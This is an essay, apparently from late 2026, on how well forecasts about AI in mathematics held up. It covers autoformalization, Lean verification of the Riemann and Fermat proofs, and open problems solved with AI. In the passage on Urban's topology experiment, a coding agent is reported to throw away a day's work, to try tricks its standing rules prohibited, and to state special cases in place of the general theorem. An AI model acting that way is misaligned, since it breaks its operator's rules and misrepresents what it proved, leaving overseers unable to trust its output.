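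Open Problems is the best of the three for judging a forecast that AI will make a "major advance", because specialists ranked the problems beforehand. Its success rates can't be compared between models, because Epoch AI removes a problem once somebody solves it. FrontierMath Erdős can provide comparable rates, as long as later models haven't seen the solutions. Every model Epoch AI had tested by late October had a published training cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems. For newer models, Epoch AI can drop the problems solved before their cutoff, but the test will then shrink as more problems are solved.

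Only First Proof can settle forecasts about whether AI writes proofs that mathematicians would want to read, because neither a checking program nor Lean assesses the writing. First Proof needs about 30 experts to judge each batch, and their standards can vary. In June they accepted a partial answer from AI to a question about probability, which the human authors had also only partly answered. A forecast that AI would "solve" that problem would have been correct by the experts' verdict, even though the full question remained open.

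## Forecasts about machine-checked proof

People were forecasting how well AI would handle formal proof long before FrontierMath Erdős required it in 2026, but they often mixed up two tasks.

The first task is autoformalization, which *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) describes as automatically translating mathematics into a language that a proof assistant can check. The second is proof search, which means finding a proof when nobody has supplied one. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (2024) lists it as a separate task.

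Take the statement that n² + n is even for every whole number n. A textbook proof says that n² + n = n(n + 1), and that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. In autoformalization the AI has this proof and must write each step in Lean. In proof search it has only the statement, and has to think of the factorisation itself. Many AI results of 2026 combine the two, because a model finds a proof in ordinary language and then translates it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof instead looked for proofs directly in Lean, an approach that it pioneered according to Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*

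### How a modern prover works

A prover repeats a short loop. The AI proposes a step or a lemma, and if the checker rejects it, the AI uses the error message to try again. In the example, it might first try to show that n² is always even. Lean will reject every proof of that, since 1² is odd, so the AI eventually tries something else. Developers can also train the model on accepted proofs to improve its later proposals. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) expected formal proof to be a better route to discovery than ordinary mathematical writing because a checker "provides a clear signal as to whether the result is successful".

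Checking each step makes a long proof much easier to complete. If a model gets each step of a 100-step proof right 90% of the time, it has about a 0.003% chance of getting them all right without a checker. If a checker catches every mistake and the model can retry the failed steps, it needs about 111 attempts in total, on average. This assumes that the overall plan is sound, because a checker can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof.

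Josef Urban, who has worked on autoformalization since 2014, describes a cheap version of the loop in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026). Urban gave a coding agent, mostly running ChatGPT 5.2, a 241-page portion of a topology textbook and a little-known proof checker called Megalodon. The agent could mark an unproved step "admit" and return to it later, and a script listed every theorem that still depended on such a step. Whenever the agent stopped, another script sent it the same instructions. Urban estimates that this happened 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks. In that time the agent wrote about 130,000 lines, for about $100.

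It also made some strange mistakes. It once threw away 9,000 lines, more than a day's work. When Urban told it to finish one lemma and do nothing else, it tried tricks that its standing rules prohibited. Early on, it sometimes stated a special case instead of the general theorem, which a checker can't catch. In slides from February 2026, the Topos Institute (2026) listed four challenges for large-scale autoformalization, the first being whether the formal version really matches the original.

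### Szegedy's superhuman mathematician

In 2019 Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist then at Google, predicted that a computer would match or exceed the best human mathematicians at solving problems within a decade. He later revised the date to 2026. Siobhan Roberts reported the forecast in The New York Times in July 2023. Eponymous Pickle's *AI Is Coming for Mathematics, Too?* (2023) includes a summary of the article, with the forecast that computers will "match or surpass human mathematicians' problem-solving ability by 2026".

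Szegedy based his reasoning on autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical writing into formal language. Mathematicians have written far more in ordinary language than in formal languages, so an AI that could translate their work would produce a huge supply of checked proofs, which developers could use to train a stronger prover. That prover could fill more of the gaps that human authors leave, and so translate more. *Towards Autoformalization of Mathematics and Code Correctness* (2023) quotes Szegedy's 2020 view that success "would represent a breakthrough for general AI". In September 2025, according to TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), he was still arguing that formal mathematics could supply the data needed to train models that surpass human scientists in specialised domains.

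Whether the forecast came true depends on which mathematicians AI has to match and whether it has to work alone. GPT-6 Astra's seven correct answers out of ten in October's First Proof test would beat most mathematicians, since the problems came from different specialities and Astra had only a day. The best evidence that AI has matched the best mathematicians is the Riemann proof. But according to a Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), that proof came out of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude.

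Astra's score of two out of 68 on FrontierMath Erdős is weak evidence against Szegedy's forecast, because the best mathematicians hadn't solved those problems either. The three First Proof problems that Astra got wrong are stronger evidence, since people had solved them. In July 2026, Kevin Buzzard said AI's latest counterexample showed that it had the potential to reach Szegedy's "supermathematician" eventually (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). He evidently didn't think it had arrived. Buzzard also called machines "abysmal" at asking questions, though Szegedy's forecast was only about solving problems.

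On balance, 2026 was a good forecast if the AI is allowed to work with an expert, and the original date of 2029 was too late. If the AI must match the best mathematicians without help, 2026 was probably somewhat too early.

Szegedy's forecast of the method has held up less well than his forecast of the date. Castelvecchi reports that many of the advances up to May 2026 came from general-purpose language models with no special mathematical training. In February's First Proof test, nearly all the AI solutions were in ordinary language, and only one had been verified in Lean. Models became good at informal mathematics before they became good at formalizing it. Formal proofs may still have contributed more than outsiders can see, since AI companies don't publish everything they train on.

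Jacob Hilton used a stricter standard in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. Hilton's "vastly superhuman" AI could formally prove or disprove, in a couple of hours, anything a human mathematician could have informally proved or disproved in, say, ten years. Hilton expected such an AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Astra's three failures in October's First Proof test show that AI hadn't yet reached that level.

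### How quickly formalization was expected to come

Terence Tao said on a panel of prize-winning mathematicians in November 2014 that mathematicians might one day write papers in a language that software would convert into formal mathematics, and that they would get an error message when the computer couldn't follow a step. The moderator and the other laureates found this preposterous, according to *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (Hartnett, 2026). Tao gave no date, so the forecast can't be called late, but within 12 years the idea was no longer preposterous.

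In 2014, Urban gave a "conservative" estimate of 25 years until autoformalization would be usable, which would be around 2039. In January 2026, after the topology experiment, Urban predicted that formalization might become "quite easy and ubiquitous" that year.

Several projects can be compared with the forecasts. In September 2025 the start-up Math, Inc. announced that its system Gauss had formalised the strong prime number theorem, which says how accurately a standard formula counts the primes. Tao and Alex Kontorovich had set this as a challenge in January 2024. Math, Inc.'s software later helped speed up the formalisation of Maryna Viazovska's Fields Medal-winning work on sphere packing, the question of how densely equal balls can fill space. Buzzard describes two more cases in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). Both are counterexamples that AI found, one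 to a conjecture of Paul Erdős's and the other to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's.

| What AI formalised | When | Time taken | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem | September 2025 | 3 weeks | about 25,000 |
| Much of a topology textbook | January 2026 | 2 weeks | about 130,000 |
| Counterexample to Erdős | June 2026 | 3 weeks | 1.2 million |
| Counterexample to Grothendieck | July 2026 | 4 hours | 1,076 |
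| Fermat's Last Theorem | September 2026 | 11 days | 13.4 million |

The Erdős counterexample shows how fast expectations changed. It relies on global class field theory, a body of number theory from the early 20th century whose proofs take over 100 pages. Buzzard writes that in 2025, formalising that theory "seemed like a fantasy". In May 2026, the company Logical Intelligence formalised only the last part of the argument and assumed the hard theorem. That month, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Castelvecchi that there was "only a handful of problems you can formalize". By 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had guided the company's Sol model to a complete formal proof. People had taken nine years to write the 2.3 million lines of Mathlib, and at that average rate, 1.2 million lines would take almost five years.

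Buzzard's own project on Fermat's Last Theorem had a budget of £1 million and was planned to last five years. According to Xena, he had promised his funder only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, whereas Anthropic's AI proved it in full. The AI finished in well under a hundredth of the planned time, though Buzzard wonders whether it cost more than £1 million.

The AI's formal version of Wiles's argument covers only prime exponents of 17 or more. Others had already formalised Fermat's Last Theorem for a class of primes that includes every odd prime below 37, so the two results together cover all odd primes. The theorem was the last unformalised entry on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems, a benchmark about 20 years old. Even if Buzzard's project had gone to plan, the list would still have been unfinished when the project ended.

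AI solved contest problems sooner. Google DeepMind's AI reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO. According to Lean's news page, AxiomProver solved eight of the 12 problems in the December 2025 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, while the contest was under way.

These successes don't provide everything people hoped to get from formalization. Buzzard still plans to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to produce a document that lets people explore the modern proof. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's code with the papers it was based on, and found that the intermediate results didn't always match. Some covered only the special curves that the proof needs. That is enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use the general result in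 another proof would still have to formalize it.

Urban's forecast for 2026 was therefore right about how easy formalization would become for people with access to the best models, but "ubiquitous" is harder to defend. Urban's 2014 estimate was about 13 years too slow.

Tao also expected that writing a formal proof would become easier than writing an ordinary one. The Grothendieck case doesn't quite fulfil this prediction, because the AI wrote a 12-page informal proof first. But the formal proof was already easier for Buzzard to check. He refused to read the informal one and asked for a Lean version, which he could check in under five minutes.

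### The Riemann proof came without a readable version

Most of these forecasts assumed that an ordinary proof would come before a formal one. The software Tao imagined in 2014 would translate a mathematician's paper, and the AI Szegedy forecast would start by translating the existing literature. But Levent Alpöge released the Riemann proof as Lean code with a four-page note and no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

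Experts had recently thought AI was far from writing long proofs at all. In May, Castelvecchi put the limit for current models at three or four pages. Luong expected Google's internal models to reach ten pages soon, but said a hundred was beyond them. In July, Buzzard told Roytburg that AI couldn't yet create a delicate 150-page proof, because models tended to bridge gaps with plausible filler. Such filler does much less harm when a checker rejects it. The May and July remarks described what AI could do at the time, so the November proof doesn't make them wrong, but anyone who read them as a forecast for the rest of the year would have been far too pessimistic.

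Nobody had to read the 17 million lines to verify them, but people did have to check that the theorem was the right one, which was much easier. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted, one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, every zero of the zeta function, meaning an input at which the function equals 0, has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement also excludes the input 1, where the function is infinite but must still have some value in Lean.

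The Lean and Mathlib communities put this statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly the same statement. This ruled out the possibility that the code had redefined the zeta function to make the problem easy. In January, Franz Huschenbeth had predicted on the Lean chat server that mathematicians' value would lie in verifying formal statements (Huschenbeth 2026). This check required almost no human judgment beyond verifying the formal statement.

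The rest was computing. Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded the results on the day of the announcement in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026):

- All 175,187 files compiled without errors.
- The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof had no blank steps.
- Lean's kernel accepted every file when it checked them again one at a time.
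- Nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, accepted the whole proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.
- Another checker, con-leche, accepted it in just over three minutes.

Nanoda and con-leche worked from an exported copy of the proof, about 62 gigabytes of plain data that can't run anything. Lean files are programs that can run commands on a computer, so malicious code in them could in principle tamper with a check. Con-leche also comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. That addresses the worry that Lean's own logic might have a flaw.

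Older versions of two checkers could not process the proof because they didn't support one of its definitions, and a third checker reached its step limit on five files. The newer version of con-leche accepted the proof, and the five files passed once Sutherland raised the limit. Neither problem counted against the proof, since no checker had found an invalid step.

The communities certified the proof the day after its release. Mathematicians, by contrast, needed months to verify Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and they found an error in the 1993 version (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*). On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours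 after posting it, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

Verification was quick because it didn't require anyone to understand why the theorem is true. A team led by Johan Commelin had already checked a theorem of Peter Scholze's in Lean without fully understanding the proof, according to a presentation from Lean (2026), but Scholze had written that proof and could explain it. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University came close to foreseeing the new situation when he told Castelvecchi in May that mathematicians didn't want AI "just outputting stuff and saying 'Yes, the theorem is true'".

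On 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude released a rewritten version of the proof that took about 76,000 lines, down from 17 million. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checkers accepted it. The reduction is a reason to distrust forecasts and comparisons based on lines of code, including those in the table above, because a large total may reflect wordiness more than difficulty.

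Sernau's group also released a "readable" edition of the proof that is about four times as long as the compact one. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has been using AI to write a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. The draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to 13 further statements, none of which it fully proves. Readers who want to know why the inequality holds still have to consult the Lean code.

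## Open problems solved with AI, from 2025 to December 2026

A year before the Riemann proof, AI helped with open problems mostly by finding published solutions that people had forgotten. By early December 2026, it had helped settle 32 of the 100 open problems that mathematicians write about most, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026). The results in this table determine how most forecasts about open problems fared.

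| Date in 2026 | Result | Found by | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture is false | OpenAI model | nine mathematicians |
| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture is false | Claude Fable | Lean |
| 1 August | Ten results in several fields | OpenAI's Astra | Lean |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under an outside force | OpenAI agents | Lean |
| 6 October | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis is true | OpenAI model | number theorists |
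| 26 October | Quantum Yang–Mills theory exists | OpenAI model | computer, then five experts |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis is true | Levent Alpöge with Claude | Lean |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge with AI | computer |
| 2 December | A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture is true | Google DeepMind agents with Carlo Pagano | Lean |
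| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false | OpenAI model | Lean |

### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's website lists more than 1,200 problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that they range from minor questions to famous conjectures, and that most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done best. In the 20 months to August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, some only because someone noticed an old proof.

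That autumn, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had joined OpenAI, used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to 10 problems and partial solutions to 11 more. Scientific American later reported that AI had helped to get about 100 problems marked as solved since October 2025, mostly by searching the literature. That total is therefore weak evidence that AI could do new mathematics.

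In December 2025 Kevin Barreto and his friend Liam Price, who had dropped out of university, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. The model made little progress when they told it that a problem was open, so they wrote prompts that made the problems sound easier. On Christmas morning Barreto announced a solution to problem 333, but a few hours later someone pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in 1977. By 4 January they had a solution to problem 728, a question about divisibility. Barreto checked the argument with Aristotle, a prover from the start-up Harmonic, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

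In January, Google DeepMind researchers reported that Gemini had gone through 700 problems on the list, solving four and finding existing solutions to nine more. In May, another DeepMind team reported that an agent had solved 9 of 353 problems from the list without human help, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that was the cost of each attempt, and it averaged $300, each solution cost about $12,000, including the failed attempts.

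Bloom was surprised that, until May, most of the new solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models rather than from AI companies. One of Barreto and Price's more significant results is their solution to problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. They published it in May with Terence Tao and other mathematicians. After OpenAI's August results, Bloom's site listed 565 of its problems as solved.

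### The unit distance conjecture

In January, Daniel Litt put AI at "about the level of a contest problem", according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. That assessment was out of date by 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946.

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be the same distance apart. In a square grid of 100 × 100 points, 19,800 pairs are one step apart. But 56,248 pairs are five steps apart, because 3² + 4² = 5², so two points can be five apart diagonally as well as along a row or column. Larger grids allow distances that work in even more directions, but the gain grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and specifically that for any fixed ε above 0, however small, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough.

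OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements that beat this limit, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0. It used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the model was general, had not been tuned for mathematics by the company, and worked without human input, according to Johnson (2026) in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*. Erdős had offered $500 for a solution.

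Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a simpler version alongside it. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, and that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close to that". Within weeks, other mathematicians substantially improved the result. Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a real-number version of Erdős's conjecture that every set of numbers has either many different sums or many different products.

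### The Jacobian conjecture

In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller made a conjecture about when a polynomial map can be undone. Such a map takes a point and calculates each coordinate of a new point using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) sends (1, 2) to (5, 2). This can be undone because the second coordinate is still y = 2, and subtracting 2² from 5 gives x = 1.

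The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map scales the area of a tiny region around a point, or its volume in three dimensions. If the determinant is 2, the map doubles the area. If it is negative, the map also turns the region into its mirror image, and if it is 0, the map squashes the region flat. In the example the determinant is 1 everywhere, since the map only slides each horizontal line sideways. Keller conjectured that if a polynomial map has the same non-zero determinant everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it.

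With one variable this is easy to prove. The determinant is just the slope, and a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line, such as −2x + 3, so one can always solve for x. With more variables, a non-zero determinant guarantees only that the map keeps nearby points separate. Two distant points could still land in the same place, and this does happen if the map can use functions other than polynomials. Consider

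(x, y) → (√2 · e^(x/2) · cos(y·e^(−x)), √2 · e^(x/2) · sin(y·e^(−x))).

The map's determinant is 1 everywhere, but it sends both (0, 0) and (0, 2π) to (√2, 0). It winds the plane around a centre using sine and cosine, which are periodic, so points a full turn apart land on the same point. Polynomials aren't periodic, so it was reasonable to think that Keller was right.

On 19 July 2026, Alpöge announced that Claude Fable had found a polynomial map that refutes the Jacobian conjecture. Roytburg reports that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but that it sends three different points to the same point. The map therefore has no inverse.

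Checking this counterexample takes two calculations. The first computes the determinant from the map's formula to confirm that every term containing a variable cancels, leaving −2. The second puts the three points into the formula to confirm that the results match. Mathematicians had confirmed the counterexample in Lean by the next morning. Finding it was much harder because there are so many possible polynomials, and Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that Fable had found it by brute force. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, was glad to be able to check the answer but also wanted an explanation, saying "it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

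### Ten results at once

AI settled several other old conjectures in July. On 10 July, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture. It was prompted to work for at least eight hours but finished in one. The conjecture says that if no single link's removal would cut off one part of a network from the rest, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. In the network formed by a cube's edges, for example, the outlines of the six faces work because every edge belongs to two faces. Alberto also lists disproofs of the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, about routing flows through a network, and of a 153-year-old conjecture by James Clerk Maxwell.

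On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, the model it released in September. People wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then formalised each one in Lean. Alpöge gave Fable the same problems, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and it solved five of them within a day.

| Subject | What Astra showed | Fable within a day? |
|---|---|---|
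| Sphere packing | A tighter upper limit on how much of a high-dimensional space equal balls can fill | no |
| Codes | Much tighter limits on how many messages a code can hold if any two must differ in many places | no |
| Group theory | Some groups are not "sofic", meaning that finite objects can't approximate them in a certain way | no |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | False | yes |
| Arithmetic circuits | Any formula for a quantity called the permanent needs on the order of n⁴/log n operations | yes |
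| Quantum games | Players' chance of winning many simultaneous rounds falls exponentially | yes |
| Closest vector problem | Hard to solve even approximately | yes |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it | yes |
| Ramsey numbers | Faster growth than any exponential (Erdős problem 183) | no |
| Extremal graph theory | Answers to Erdős problems 146 and 180 | no |

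To picture the Ramsey result, suppose a coloured line joins every pair of guests at a party. With two colours, any six guests include three who are all joined by the same colour. With three colours, it takes 17 guests to guarantee this. Astra proved that the number of guests needed grows faster than any exponential as the number of colours increases.

OpenAI estimated that the tokens used to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, or $200 per result. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, notes that this estimate excludes failed attempts and the cost of developing Astra. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success.

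Fable's five solutions suggest that existing models could have settled some of these problems earlier if somebody had asked them to. It found basically the same argument as Astra only on Ehrhart's conjecture. But Alpöge knew beforehand which problems an AI could solve. A month earlier, without that knowledge, the computer scientist Henry Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the quantum games problem and made little progress. Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016, and Astra's proof started from that work.

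### Blowup in the equations of fluid flow

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity of a fluid changes. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers one of its $1 million Millennium Prizes for determining whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so. The alternative is "blowup", in which the equations produce infinite speeds after a finite time.

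A much simpler equation shows how this can happen. Suppose a quantity y starts at 1 and grows at the rate y² per second. After t seconds, y = 1/(1 − t), which is 2 after half a second, 10 after 0.9 seconds and infinite after one second. In a fluid, viscosity, or internal friction, opposes such runaway growth, and mathematicians did not know which effect would be stronger.

On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that blowup can occur when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The prize rules allow such a force. A smooth force never becomes infinite, so the infinite speeds have to come from the motion of the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof, and Awan's *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) reports that it took 88 hours.

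Binder estimates that the computing for Navier–Stokes cost about $2.7 million. For nine problems that were more typical, Binder estimates an average of $110 per solution, and for 49 problems the average cost of a Lean proof is $940. These estimates are rough because the companies publish little about their computing. If they are close to right, Navier–Stokes cost thousands of times as much as a typical solved problem, so the low cost of Astra's ten results is a poor guide to the cost of solving the hardest problems.

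OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in an October paper that the two don't correspond. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who disputes OpenAI's credit for the September result, released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blowup can occur in the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check. Tao wrote in a blog post that day that both written proofs were readable but the Navier–Stokes one was incomplete.

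### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis and Yang–Mills theory

Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the Riemann hypothesis through a way of estimating how many primes there are. The method is to treat each whole number x as if it had a 1 in ln x chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, and add up the chances. Up to a million, the total is about 78,627, and the actual number of primes is 78,498. According to the Riemann hypothesis, the error never gets much larger than the square root of the upper limit, or 1,000 for a million.

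The size of the error depends on the zeros of the zeta function. Mathematicians already knew that every zero relevant to the primes has a real part between 0 and 1. The further any of these real parts is from ½, its value under the hypothesis, the larger the error can be. The "quasi" version is the weaker claim that the real parts stay some fixed distance away from 0 and 1. OpenAI's proof shows that they lie between 1/8 and 7/8.

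There are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes up to 10⁸⁰. Leaving aside constants and slowly growing factors, OpenAI's result limits the error in the estimate to 10⁷⁰, and the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to 10⁴⁰. The weaker limit is enough for many purposes. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that "the vast majority of consequences" of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the quasi version.

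The proof was one of 377 results that OpenAI released on 6 October, most of which came from a single prompt. Number theorists worked through this one and could explain it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof relies partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech helped develop. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", whereas mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts.

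On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. The proof settles half of another Millennium Prize problem. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had calculated with it for decades, but nobody had proved that an exact mathematical object existed behind the calculations. Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November.

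### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge had been working with Claude for months when OpenAI made its October release. His timeline of the Riemann proof starts on 6 October with one of OpenAI's results and ends on 16 November with a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The generalised hypothesis makes the same claim about a wider family of functions. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of how they found the proof.

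Their approach comes from an easier version of the problem, the Riemann hypothesis for curves such as the one in FrontierMath's sample problem. This version is Weil's theorem, which limits the number of points on those curves. Sergei Stepanov later found a more elementary proof. His method constructs a polynomial that is zero many times at every point to be counted, in the sense that (x − 3)⁵ is zero five times at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times at each point, there can be at most 100 points.

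Repeated zeros are closely tied to differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had a simplified setting in which two different ideas could be combined, and guided Claude to the matching situation for the primes. This led them to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. By chaining many theta lifts, they could imitate repeated zeros. Claude suggested using √X links for the primes up to X, or a million links for the primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected the length of the chain to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

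He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". But the initial ideas and the choice of direction were partly his, so the proof is not an autonomous result. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Torres cites, says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

### Late November and December

On 25 November Google posted six papers by Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on Gemini 4. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people contributed only the initial prompt. One paper gives the fastest method of factoring whole numbers that anyone has proved will always work, improving on a 1992 result. It doesn't threaten encryption, because the programs people already use are about as fast in practice, though nobody has proved that they always will be.

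Google researchers also used Gemini 4 to prove the three-dimensional case of the Hadwiger covering conjecture. In this case, the conjecture is that eight smaller copies of any convex solid are enough to cover the original. A cube needs all eight, because no smaller copy can cover two of its corners.

On 2 December Google DeepMind posted two papers on a problem about factorisation. Whole numbers split into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If √−5 is added to the whole numbers, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors splits further. A finite set called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails in each system.

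In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups vary across many such systems. One prediction concerns how many elements of the group give 1 when raised to the fifth power. This number is always 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5, and they predicted that it would average exactly 2 for systems built from the square root of a negative number. If only 1 and 5 occurred, a quarter of the systems would have 5, since ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 5 = 2.

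Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the corresponding statement for third powers in 1971. For fifth powers, the best earlier result was an upper bound from 2000, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). For number systems up to size X, it allowed the average to grow like the fourth root of X, which is 1,000 when X is a trillion. Cogentic proved in a 191-page paper that the average is 2. Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and Google DeepMind, guided the work. Cogentic also proved the main theorems in Lean, though Google DeepMind published the papers before the code, as Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports. The proof covers one case of the conjecture, and similar predictions for 7 and larger primes remain unproved.

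The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture followed two days later. An ordinary sphere is the two-dimensional surface of a ball in three-dimensional space, and the four-dimensional sphere is the corresponding surface in five-dimensional space. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches them point for point. A smooth match also requires that neither the map nor its inverse have corners or infinitely steep places. The conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly.

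GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference between continuous and smooth matches with y = x³. This function matches the number line with itself continuously but not smoothly, because its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at 0. The line still has a smooth match with itself, given by y = x. Refuting the conjecture requires a space for which no smooth match exists.

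An internal OpenAI model constructed such spaces, known as exotic spheres, in six papers dated 4 December. To rule out every smooth match, the model used invariants, quantities that must be equal whenever two spaces match smoothly. The main paper uses an invariant from Khovanov homology, a theory that grew out of the study of knots, and the Lean proof uses a different one. The Lean proof establishes that at least one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, but it does not cover the papers' further result that there are infinitely many.

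### Whether AI was only picking easy problems

Most of the best-known AI results from May to July were counterexamples, and some mathematicians wondered that summer whether AI was especially good at finding them. Binder tested this by ranking open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers. Explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the problems people had solved over the previous decade.

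Fame didn't protect a problem either.

| Rank by number of mentions | Solved from 1975 to 2025 | Solved since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 |

Before 2026, mathematicians solved about 1% of the top 300 problems each year. AI and people using AI then solved almost a third in about six months. The high rate in the top ten may reflect luck or extra computing, since companies have the most to gain from solving famous problems. Mentions are an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a problem can be famous for its applications and still have a fairly short solution. But if AI could solve only obscure problems that nobody had tried seriously, the problems at the top of the list should have stayed open much longer than those at the bottom.

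### What was still open in early December

The second half of the Yang–Mills problem, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November. Solving it requires proving that any state of the theory other than empty space has at least some fixed amount of energy. A proof would help explain why the strong nuclear force acts only over very short distances.

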